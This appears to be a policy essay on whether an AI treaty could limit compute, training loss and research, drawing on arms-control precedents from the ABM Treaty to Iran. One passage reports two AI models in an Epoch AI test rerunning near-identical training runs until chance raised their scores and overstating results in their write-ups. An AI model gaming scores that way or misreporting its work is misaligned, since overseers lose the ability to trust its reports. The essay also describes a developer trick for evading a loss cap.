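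Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on limits based partly on loss, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Unlike a compute threshold, these limits would not have to be lowered as pretraining methods improve, because they apply to the result of training, however few chips it takes. But they would not reveal a model that its developer had not declared.

Loss also measures only part of what makes a model capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve and set out the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years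 apart, while the models became far more useful. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability.

Ivanov estimated this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026). Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, ability still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. A cap on loss might therefore halve the speed of progress at most. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Companies under a cap would also have a strong reason to put more effort into the stages it didn't restrict.

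A developer could also manipulate the score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its loss is infinite and it complies with any limit. Auditors would spot this trick easily, but subtler versions might be hard to tell from ordinary engineering choices.

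Larsen and colleagues support a cap on loss despite these problems. They worry more about improvements that companies discover but can't use. These would pile up while the cap was in force, and a company that broke the agreement could use them all at once. Spies could also steal them. A cap on compute has a similar problem, except that developers could use each new method immediately in runs below the threshold.

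### How long a threshold would last

A threshold's useful life follows directly from the rate. If the compute needed for an ability falls r-fold a year, the time it takes to fall a hundredfold is

t = log(100) / log(r)

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and start monitoring it at 10²² FLOP. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, an ability that now needs 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 10²² FLOP after about 4.2 years. This would take 1.5 years at the twentyfold rate in the MIRI researcher's forecast, and 1.1 years at sixtyfold. The table applies the same formula to the published estimates.

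| Study | What it measured | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Test scores of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold | 7.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extended to large runs, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 6.2 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 4.4 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Test scores, without distilled models | 6-fold | 2.6 |
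| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Test scores, with distilled models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 1.7 to 1.1 |

The change would greatly reduce the number of chips a developer needs. About 230 chips, each performing 500 trillion useful operations a second, can complete 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. Completing 10²² FLOP in the same time takes only two or three. Inspectors have a fair chance of finding a few hundred chips in one building, but very little chance of finding three.

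The first two rows suggest that a threshold could last for most of a decade, but they exclude improvements after pretraining, which have driven much of the recent progress. The last row includes those improvements but is somewhat inflated by test-taking and distillation. For an ability that no released model has yet, it seems sensible to assume that algorithms improve threefold to tenfold a year, which gives negotiators two to four years. For an ability that people can already download, they should probably expect less than two.

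Nuclear inspectors have never had to work with a threshold that shrinks every year. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235. If it shrank threefold each year, it would be 8.3 kg after one year, 2.8 kg after two, 0.9 kg after three and 0.3 kg after four. Over those four years, the uranium that Iran held before the 2026 conflict would go from about ten significant quantities to more than 850 without any further enrichment. A measurement error of half a kilogram, which is tolerable when the significant quantity is 25 kg, would then be larger than the significant quantity itself. If the quantity shrank twentyfold each year, it would be about 60 grams after two years.

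The members of an AI treaty would have to halve their compute threshold every seven or eight months to keep up with algorithms that improve threefold a year, and every twelve weeks if the algorithms improve twentyfold a year.

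## Whether better algorithms can be found without large computers

Algorithms might not keep improving as fast as they do now under a limit on chips, because researchers use chips to find and test new methods. Inspectors monitoring data centres would see most of this research if it needs many chips, but very little of it if a few are enough. The evidence suggests that many useful ideas start in small experiments, but researchers have been using more and more compute to develop and confirm them.

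### What 36 past methods required

Barnett (2025) made the first attempt to measure this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He chose two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, because their developers had described the training in detail. He then listed 36 pretraining methods that these models or their direct predecessors used. The methods include better network designs, ways to prepare text, and ways to divide the work among many chips.

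For each method, Barnett estimated the total compute for all the models trained by the researchers in the paper that introduced it, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded how much hardware they had, because a test can require many chips but few operations. For example, someone who invents a way to spread training over hundreds of chips may only need to run it for a few minutes. The table gives some of his estimates, with hardware expressed as the equivalent number of H100s.

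| Method | Year | What it does | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | Network design behind today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.1 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | Divides the data a chip must hold during training among many chips | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Does part of a transformer's arithmetic with less use of memory | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
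| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Balance a model's size against its training text | 1.1 × 10²³ | Not reported |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several pieces of text at once | 3.9 × 10²³ | Not reported |

Gundlach and colleagues credit the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws with most of the progress up to 2023, but the two discoveries took very different amounts of computation. One H100, at 500 trillion useful operations a second, could repeat all the transformer experiments in 22 hours. The Chinchilla experiments would take eight H100s about ten months.

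Barnett next asked how many of the 36 methods researchers could have developed under a cap on compute. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, would still have allowed about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s. Nine of the methods needed a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways to do the same arithmetic, so researchers can check that the result is as good without training a whole model. At least five of the nine needed more than eight H100s, mainly because they spread training over many chips. A secret project with little hardware could not test those five properly, but it would also have little use for them.

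Barnett concludes that a cap on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also doubts that American export controls on chips would slow it in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

Barnett's figures show why MIRI, where he works, wants governments to restrict research as well as chips. The published experiments on each method used less than 10²² FLOP in total for 24 of the 36 methods, and less than 10²⁴ FLOP for all 36. Under MIRI's draft treaty, inspection of training runs would start at 10²² FLOP and the ban at 10²⁴. The result suits MIRI's argument, but Barnett published his estimate for every method, so others can check them.

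### Newer methods used more compute

Barnett found that, excluding methods on the list with negligible compute, the FLOP used in the experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, with an uncertainty range of 1.9 to 3.4. The computing power of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must also have been spending more.

This matters a great deal for the finding about GPT-2, because none of the eight methods from 2024, out of 36 in total, would have fitted under that cap. Seven of the eight used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, about thirty times the limit. If the trend continued until 2028, the typical new method would take 10²⁴ FLOP and around 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks a cap at that level might slow progress, and it would still be well below what companies used to train their best models in 2025.

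It is hard to tell whether the newer methods needed so much compute. Ideas that can be found with little compute may be running out, or researchers may have used more chips because they had them. Seven of the eight methods from 2024 came from Meta or DeepSeek, which were testing ideas for their own large models and had plenty of hardware.

### What the study leaves out

Several gaps in the data make caps look weaker than they would be. Barnett counted only the experiments in the final papers, which leaves out failed attempts and early trials. He also left out the earlier research that each method built on and later work to confirm that it helped in larger models. The hardware comparison covers only 23 methods, because the other papers lack enough detail about their equipment. Nine of the 13 missing methods used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, which would take eight H100s about half a year. Barnett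 also had no data on closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which run some of the largest experiments. Their secret methods may well have needed more compute, but outsiders can't check.

Other limitations of the study make caps look more effective than they would be. The researchers mostly had no reason to save compute. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier, and concentrate on ideas that take little compute to test. If the cap limited only hardware, they could also run the same chips for longer. The study covers only pretraining, and when Barnett wrote it, companies generally used much less compute for the later stages. Methods for those stages therefore probably took less compute to develop, and including them would have raised the share of methods that a cap allowed. That may have changed as companies put more compute into reinforcement learning.

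The missing data on failed experiments is probably the most serious gap, but it doesn't overturn the result for the past. Even if researchers used ten times as much compute as they reported, 15 of the 36 methods would still have fitted under the GPT-2 cap, by Barnett's figures. His estimates are a weaker guide to the future, because the share of new methods that would fit under a fixed cap has been falling.

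### Proving that a method works at scale

People who favour monitoring chips can accept that finding a new idea takes little computing power and still argue that confirming it takes a lot. Many methods that work in a small model don't improve a large one, and a company won't risk a training run costing tens of millions of dollars on a method it has barely tested. Inspectors who missed the discovery might therefore still notice the computing used to confirm it.

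Barnett's list contains two good examples. In 2022, OpenAI researchers published a method called fill-in-the-middle, which trains a model to supply missing text in the middle of a document. Their experiments used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP. Two years later, DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10²² FLOP to retest the method for its own models. DeepSeek also used 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP on its own version of multi-token prediction, although Meta had already published extensive tests of the technique.

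Small experiments can also lead researchers to reject a good method. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, distinguished methods that help models of any size about equally from methods that help mainly large ones. They trained small models of two sizes with and without several of these methods. The methods they expected to help at any size together reduced the compute needed by up to a factor of 3.5. The methods they expected to help mainly large models made the smaller of the two sizes worse and made little difference to the larger. A researcher with only a few chips might well have abandoned these methods.

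The transformer does not fit this argument well. Its advantage grows with model size, but its inventors could see its value using one machine. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that training the basic version took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. An earlier system for translating English into German had taken 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, over twenty times as much, and did no better. Nobody yet knew how good a very large transformer would be, but the small experiments gave ample reason to build one.

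Researchers can also learn a lot about a large training run by training a series of small models of increasing size and extrapolating from the results. Meta used 6.6 × 10²² FLOP on such experiments to plan the training of its largest Llama 3 model, which took nearly 600 times as much compute. The biggest run in the series used about 10²² FLOP, roughly the threshold at which inspectors under MIRI's draft treaty would start comparing the code with their list of approved techniques.

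How much a project needs to test a new method depends on the size of the model it plans to train. A company about to train a huge model wants evidence from fairly large ones. A secret project with 100 chips only needs the method to work on 100 chips, which it can test directly. The need for large-scale tests is therefore a good safeguard while a dangerous system takes a very large training run, but it becomes less useful as better algorithms reduce the compute required.

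### The comparison with a test ban

A researcher who has an idea but no large data centre is like a weapon designer under a nuclear test ban, who can calculate but not test. If AI researchers had to confirm their most important ideas with very large training runs, a limit on those runs would restrict what they could learn, much as a test ban restricts weapon designers.

The comparison is weaker on detection. Sensors in other countries can pick up a nuclear explosion, but a training run looks much like any other heavy use of a data centre unless inspectors have access to the site. AI researchers can also learn more from small tests than weapon designers can, as Meta's experiments show. A successful training run leaves its owner with a finished model, whereas a nuclear test destroys the device.

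Past results are also much easier to obtain in AI. The nuclear powers kept their test data secret, whereas Meta and DeepSeek published many of their results. Anyone planning a hidden project could start with dozens of methods that others have already confirmed at great expense.

### A contest on eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives some idea of what people can discover with little hardware. Each entry runs on eight H100s, the same hardware as in Barnett's cap, and has to reach a fixed loss on a fixed collection of web text. The model has 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contestants set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half, a 31-fold speedup.

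*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post on LessWrong, reports that almost all of the gain came from doing fewer operations. The gain would therefore count as algorithmic progress under a treaty that limits FLOP.

METR analysed the contest in 2026 and sorted the records by where the ideas came from. Methods that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, methods they adapted made it another 3 times as fast, and methods they invented made it only another 1.6 times as fast. Most of the improvement thus depended on research that other people had done, in some cases with much more compute. Inventions became more common as the contest went on and made up a third of the records after January 2025. Still, a 1.6-fold improvement in nearly two years is far slower than the threefold improvement a year that many proposals assume.

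One of those inventions, Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training, had a large effect outside the contest. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes how Muon came from original research on the contest's code in October 2024 and cut the training time by 21%. Developers later used it for large Chinese models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Muon supports both sides of the argument, because a few people with very little hardware discovered it, but Kimi's developers, who had a great deal of hardware, had to modify it before it worked well in a model that large.

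METR also interviewed two contestants who had set 25 records between them. Each had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, and they mostly tried out ideas on a single chip. They spent much of their time on ideas that failed. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one of them said. This is probably less true of companies working on leading models. A test in the contest takes a couple of minutes, and a trick that shortens it by a few seconds may be useless in a model a thousand times as large.

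### How well AI systems do research

If ideas are the bottleneck, AI systems that could produce good ones would greatly speed up research done with only a few chips. To test whether they can, Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time for experiments and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that people had recently published, which neither model had seen.

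GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results. Newer models that had probably been exposed to the paper did better but still did not fully match the human method, which suggests that AI systems also have trouble implementing ideas they have already been exposed to.

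*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test with a similar outcome. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

These tests cover only three research projects, and companies have already released stronger models. The tests suggest that in mid-2026 an AI system could not replace a good researcher on an open-ended problem. They provide less evidence about how much it could speed up the work of a person who chose the problem and checked the answers.

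OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes that kind of cooperation. In September the company announced an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for each day of human work. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company also had more chips by then.

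People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI cautions that research as a whole is probably speeding up by less than these figures. It also has an interest in appearing to make rapid progress. But its account fits METR's finding that AI was already accelerating progress at Anthropic, and OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

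### What automated research would do to monitoring

MIRI's plan to interview and track researchers relies partly on the fact that few people can advance the field. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a government would struggle to recruit many of them for a secret project without anyone noticing. AI systems that could do the research would remove that obstacle, but the project would still need chips to run the AI researchers and test their ideas.

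Testing ideas could take most of the chips. METR let several models try to speed up the NanoGPT code, with a budget of up to $10,000 per attempt. The best of them gained about 1.5%, roughly what one or two human contributions achieve. In most attempts, experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost, and running the model accounted for the rest. METR thought its set-up was wasteful, and a better one would presumably need fewer experiments. OpenAI also names compute as one of the factors limiting its research, and expects compute may become more important as AI systems remove other bottlenecks.

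This is fairly good news for inspectors, since a project that relied on AI researchers would still need to experiment. But each model in Epoch AI's test had 3,000 hours of chip time, or about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is half the level at which inspectors under MIRI's draft would start to review a training run. AI systems might also need very few experiments to find faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, because they can check much of that work mathematically.

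Inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of concerns about the model's hacking ability. In the following week, OpenAI assigned 59% fewer chips to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. A treaty that banned one kind of experiment might similarly redirect research without reducing it much.

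If a finished model could do AI research by itself, the chips that run such models would become much more important to watch. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. He argues that inspectors would have to look for forbidden work on small groups of chips or confirm that those chips ran only approved models. He thinks preventing anyone from training a model that can do AI research would be far easier, especially since a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

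MIRI's draft treaty would let an owner keep 16 H100s unregistered. These chips have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, and Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at around one terabyte, so the owner could probably run one of those models. If open models of that size become able to do research unaided, the limit on unregistered chips would have to be much lower.

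## What happened when negotiators and inspectors tried to limit research

MIRI's plan to put inspectors in AI laboratories has more precedents in arms control than is usually recognised. Nuclear treaties mostly did not restrict knowledge, but the United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about whether a treaty could limit research on missile defence. Inspectors later investigated weapon design work in Iraq, South Africa, Libya and Iran.

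### Where the missile defence treaty drew its line

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. Each government feared that if its rival could shoot down its missiles, it would have to build many more. The treaty banned defence of a whole country and let each side protect only two small areas, which a 1974 protocol cut to one. For some systems, the ban also covered development and testing. In Article V, reprinted in The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*, each side promised "not to develop, test, or deploy" missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile equipment on land.

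The treaty did not define "develop". When the Senate considered it in 1972, Senator Henry Jackson asked where the ban would start. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, replied in writing that it would start when "field testing is initiated on either a prototype or breadboard model". (A breadboard model is a rough working version built to try out a design.) Laboratory work remained legal. Smith explained that one important consideration had been the difficulty of verifying the early stages of development by national technical means. He said the Soviet delegation understood "develop" the same way.

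Mayhew and colleagues point out that the two governments had only national technical means to verify the ABM Treaty, so neither could have enforced a rule about work inside a laboratory. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* gives much the same reason for starting the ban at field tests. The negotiators began the ban at the first stage a satellite could see, much as the 1963 test ban had covered only the explosions that each side could detect from outside.

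One provision did concern knowledge directly. It barred both sides from giving other countries technical descriptions or blueprints prepared specially for building missile defences. Satellites could not have detected a breach, so verification depended on intelligence work, as it did for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons.

In the 1980s the Reagan administration challenged the limit on field tests. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to shield the United States from missiles, partly with new technologies such as lasers in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed countries to develop and test systems based on new physical concepts. Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense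 Initiative*, found the legal basis for this reading very shaky. De Tar (1988), in *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*, also rejected it after reviewing the Senate hearings and the negotiating record. Congress and the NATO allies protested, and the administration said it would keep to the older reading for the time being. According to Harbour, Congress then refused to pay for tests that went beyond that reading. Both sides agreed throughout that the treaty allowed research.

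Even when Soviet satellites could watch a test, its legality could be disputed. In 1988 the Defense Department defended a planned experiment called Zenith Star, in which a laser in orbit would attack rockets. It argued that the experiment was not a missile defence test, partly because the target rockets would be accelerating downwards, whereas real missiles accelerate upwards. Smith had complained in 1985 that an official report on SDI's compliance read like the work of tax lawyers.

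The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew because President George W. Bush wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited. Neither country had built a nationwide defence by then. It is hard to know how much drawing the line at field tests contributed to this, because the technology was expensive and immature, and the two governments might have chosen not to build one anyway.

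### The Soviet attempt to ban research

In March 1985 the Soviet Union proposed a much stricter rule at arms control talks in Geneva. According to a secret 1986 CIA analysis, *Soviet Proposals to Restrict SDI Activities*, Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the development, testing and deployment of "space-strike arms", and they counted scientific research as development. "Space-strike arms" meant all weapons in space and weapons on earth that could hit objects in orbit.

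In an interview that January, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had already acknowledged that a ban on research would be hard to verify, particularly when the research consisted of preparing papers inside a laboratory. He noted that testing areas were usually next to laboratories and suggested that the ban might begin with outdoor tests.

His negotiators struggled to say which research they meant. They told the Americans they did not object to basic or exploratory work and wanted to stop only "purposeful" research, which aimed to produce a specific weapon under a military contract. This made the rule depend on why someone was doing an experiment. The American consultants of 1946 had rejected inspections of national nuclear plants partly because inspectors would have had to judge the same thing.

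Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, tried to clear up the confusion in an interview with *Time* magazine that August. He said he meant Pentagon projects that were about to produce models and move to outdoor tests, not fundamental science, which would continue in any case. He thought satellites able to read car licence plates could certainly monitor those projects. A few days later he complained to two visiting American senators that the White House, Congress and the press had exploited the proposal. He repeated their objection that nobody can verify "what is inside a scientist's brain when he fiddles with equations", and replied that verification becomes possible once the work leaves the laboratory and involves scale models and military contracts.

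In the spring of 1986 the Soviet side dropped the words "scientific research" and proposed a ban on building or testing mockups and test models of space-based missile defences. The CIA concluded that Moscow had changed its wording mainly because banning science had little credibility in the West, and noted that the new definition would stop the same activities. The new position was stricter in one respect, because it also covered mockups inside laboratories, whereas in 1985 Soviet negotiators had hinted that they would settle for a ban on outdoor tests.

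To verify that, inspectors would have had to enter the laboratories. In the autumn of 1985 the United States had proposed "open labs", in which each side would visit the other's space weapon laboratories to clear up misunderstandings about its research. Gorbachev agreed to open Soviet laboratories, but only to verify a ban on space weapons. The American offer included no limit on research, which the Soviets wanted before granting access. A summit in Reykjavik in October 1986 broke down when Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Three years later the Soviet Union stopped requiring an agreement on missile defence as a condition for cutting long-range weapons.

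The CIA also noticed that the proposed rule would affect the two countries differently. Soviet designers built mockups only after the government had approved a weapon for full development, whereas American engineers often built them before choosing a design. A ban on mockups would therefore have stopped American work at an earlier stage. A treaty on AI research could easily have the same fault. If it limited only large experiments, for example, it would favor a company that tests its ideas on many small models over one that relies on a few large experiments.

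### Iraq after its defeat

The United Nations Security Council went much further with Iraq. Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire after the 1991 Gulf War, barred Iraq from having nuclear weapons or any related research and development facilities. Iraq had to declare such facilities, and the IAEA could also inspect other sites. Because the resolution covered research, inspectors did not have to show that a laboratory held nuclear material before investigating it.

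In September 1991 a team led by the American inspector David Kay searched offices in Baghdad and found papers on Iraq's nuclear weapon programme, including a progress report on the weapon's design. Iraqi officials confiscated some of the papers and returned only part of them. The next day the inspectors found more and refused to hand them over, so Iraqi guards held the team in a car park for four days. Iraq let the inspectors leave with the documents after the Security Council intervened. The papers helped show that Al Atheer, which Iraq had presented as an ordinary materials research centre, was a main site for weapon design. The IAEA had the site's key buildings destroyed in 1992.

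Inspectors still missed a great deal. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government, presumably worried about what he would reveal, led inspectors to a chicken farm that held hundreds of thousands of pages of records. It also admitted to a crash programme in 1990 and 1991 to make a single bomb from reactor fuel, a plan that four years of the most intrusive inspections in the IAEA's history had not uncovered.

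By late 1997 the agency had a coherent picture of the old programme and saw no sign that Iraq could still produce material for a weapon. It could not account for some design documents or establish how much foreign help Iraq had received. It also warned that the scientists still had their expertise, which inspectors could not remove.

When inspections resumed in 2002, a new resolution gave inspectors the right to interview anyone in private, even outside Iraq. Many scientists insisted on having a witness or a tape recorder. In January 2003 inspectors found about 2,000 pages of documents, mostly on lasers, in one scientist's home, but these added little to what the IAEA already knew. In March the agency reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. After the invasion, American investigators confirmed that the programme had ended in 1991.

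They also learned that Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's centrifuge work, had buried drawings and parts in his garden. Inspectors had never found them, but could still reach the correct conclusion about the programme because Iraq had no working plant in which to use the drawings.

### South Africa's disclosure

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about them in March 1993. The country's safeguards agreement gave the IAEA the right to check its nuclear material, but the agency's investigation of the old weapon programme depended largely on the government's invitation to inspect any relevant place.

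The agency brought in weapon specialists from nuclear-armed countries. They interviewed former staff, visited the buildings and compared the dismantling records with the remaining highly enriched uranium. The figures were consistent with what South Africa had declared. Inspectors also watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable. Soviet and American satellites had spotted that site in 1977, and foreign pressure had led South Africa to abandon it before any test. Preparing a test site outdoors had exposed part of the programme many years before the government would discuss it.

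The IAEA could not check the weapon designs in the same way, because the government had destroyed most of the technical documents before de Klerk's speech. This was a sensible way to keep the designs from spreading, but it left inspectors with fewer records for reconstructing the programme. The government also could not destroy what its engineers remembered. Two men who had done business with South Africa's nuclear programme later helped the Khan network produce enrichment equipment for Libya, and pleaded guilty in South African courts in 2007 and 2008.

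### Libya's copied designs

Libya had bought weapon drawings from the same network. When it gave up its programme in December 2003, it invited the IAEA and American and British experts to inspect what it had. It also agreed to act as though the additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, was already in force. Because Libya wanted to be believed, the inspectors' formal legal rights mattered little.

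In January 2004 the IAEA sealed Libya's weapon documents, and the United States flew them out of the country. Only inspectors from countries with nuclear weapons examined them closely, so that the IAEA would not itself spread the design. Libya said it had never used the drawings and had nobody qualified to assess them. Inspectors found no facilities for building a weapon, which supported this account.

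Investigators could not establish who else had the design. They found electronic versions, along with plans for a more advanced weapon, on computers belonging to a Swiss family of engineers who had worked with Khan. The IAEA reported in 2008 that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which made it easier to share. The Swiss government had already destroyed the family's files under the agency's supervision, but officials later found another set in the federal prosecutors' archives. If a government could overlook copies in its own offices, inspectors would have little chance of confirming that a foreign AI company had deleted every copy of a method.

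### Iran's weapon file

When the IAEA began to investigate Iran's weapon work, Iran had neither lost a war nor chosen to disclose its past. From 2005 the agency received documents from other governments about a project that Iranian officials called the Amad Plan. In November 2011 it published a detailed list of concerns, including work on explosives, computer modelling, preparations for a test and the design of a missile payload. Iran said much of the evidence was forged.

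The IAEA relied on Iran's safeguards agreement and on Security Council resolutions. Resolution 1929 of 2010 required Iran to give inspectors access to the sites, people and documents they asked for. The agency particularly wanted to see a building at the Parchin military complex, where it suspected Iran had installed a large chamber for explosive tests. Iran refused for more than three years, while satellite pictures showed demolition and earthmoving around the building. When Iran allowed sampling in September 2015, its own technicians took the samples under the agency's supervision, and the IAEA's director general found the building empty.

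In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapon effort until the end of 2003 and had continued some of it afterwards. It found no credible signs of this work after 2009. It judged that the effort had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring certain skills. The evidence did not support Iran's explanation of the Parchin building, but changes to the site had seriously weakened the agency's ability to find out what had happened there. The IAEA's governing board closed the file that month so that the new nuclear deal could go ahead.

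In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of the Amad Plan from a warehouse in Tehran. Information from several sources led the IAEA to request access to places that Iran had not declared, and it found uranium particles at three of them. In May 2025 the agency reported that Iran had run a structured nuclear programme with undeclared material until the early 2000s. Inspectors learned most about old research when someone leaked or stole documents, or when an experiment left traces of uranium.

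### Whether the IAEA may investigate without nuclear material

As Mayhew and colleagues explain, the standard safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. Iran and some international lawyers therefore argued that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had no right to ask about explosives or computer models that involved no such material. In the mid-2000s the IAEA itself told its board that its authority over possible weapon work was limited without some link to nuclear material.

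Supporters of a wider mandate answer that inspectors must check whether a country has declared all its nuclear material, and that a secret effort to design a weapon is a good reason to suspect it has not. They conclude that the agency may ask about design work because such work suggests hidden uranium or plutonium. This argument seems to justify asking questions, but it gives inspectors a weaker claim to enter a laboratory that plainly holds no nuclear material.

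The additional protocol extends the agency's reach a little by requiring countries that accept it to declare some research on producing and processing nuclear fuel, even if the research uses no nuclear material. This is one of the few cases in which governments routinely declare research to international inspectors. But its definition of this research excludes theoretical and basic scientific work and does not cover weapon design. It also concerns the fuel industry, whose experiments usually lead to equipment that inspectors can look for.

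### Section T of the 2015 nuclear deal

Iran and six major powers tried to fill this gap in their 2015 deal. Section T of the deal's first annex banned four kinds of activity that could help someone design a nuclear weapon. Iran promised not to use computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices, and accepted limits on certain explosive systems, measuring instruments and neutron sources. It could use some of the equipment for other purposes if the parties approved and the work remained open to monitoring.

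Section T is probably the closest nuclear precedent for a ban on AI research, because it prohibited a particular kind of computation regardless of the machine used. It is a discouraging precedent because the negotiators did not require Iran to declare its relevant computers or software, and they gave inspectors no specific procedure for checking the ban.

In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said that his agency had limited tools for verifying this section, and asked the parties to clarify what it should do. The Russian government said the agency had no mandate to verify the section. Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the United Nations, replied that a promise nobody could enforce was empty. The parties had not resolved the dispute when the United States left the deal in May 2018. The ban may still have been useful, because any leaked evidence of weapon simulations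 would have shown a clear violation, but the IAEA was unlikely to find such evidence by itself.

### Paying scientists to do something else

The International Science and Technology Center, which MIRI cites as a precedent, gave former Soviet weapon scientists civilian work without anyone having to verify what they knew. According to Barish (2010), a physicist whose field took part in the programme, governments agreed to create the center in November 1992. It had its headquarters in Moscow, and its projects kept the scientists in touch with foreign colleagues.

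Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, wrote that the International Science and Technology Center had kept thousands of scientists at home doing peaceful work. Both men had helped run the center, so they were hardly neutral, and many of those scientists might have stayed anyway. The National Research Council also concluded, in *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), that the center had improved international security.

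The best evidence comes from a survey of about 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. Ball and Gerber, in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, reported that roughly a fifth would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and that scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to. However, the survey measured willingness rather than behaviour, and scientists who won grants may have already differed from the others. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* adds that the State Department's programme for the center paid for the survey, and that Russia's atomic energy ministry barred the researchers from its institutes. The sample therefore left out many of the people who mattered most for nuclear weapons.

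These efforts seem to have missed at least one specialist. The IAEA's 2011 report on Iran described a foreign expert who had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapon programme and had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. Journalists identified him as a former Soviet scientist. He denied helping with nuclear weapons and said his field was making tiny diamonds with explosives.

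Russia left the center in 2015, and its headquarters moved to Kazakhstan. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* had linked the planned departure to Russian scientists' declining political influence. The programme depended on the host government's consent and on scientists who needed the money. Both conditions would be hard to reproduce for well-paid AI researchers.

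### Killing the people who know

Israel has tried to set back Iran's nuclear programme by killing its scientists. In June 2025 it began a bombing campaign that killed at least 14 of them, according to Joshua Zarka, its ambassador to France. Several had decades of experience. Assassins widely believed to work for Israel had killed others since 2010, including Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of the Amad Plan, in 2020.

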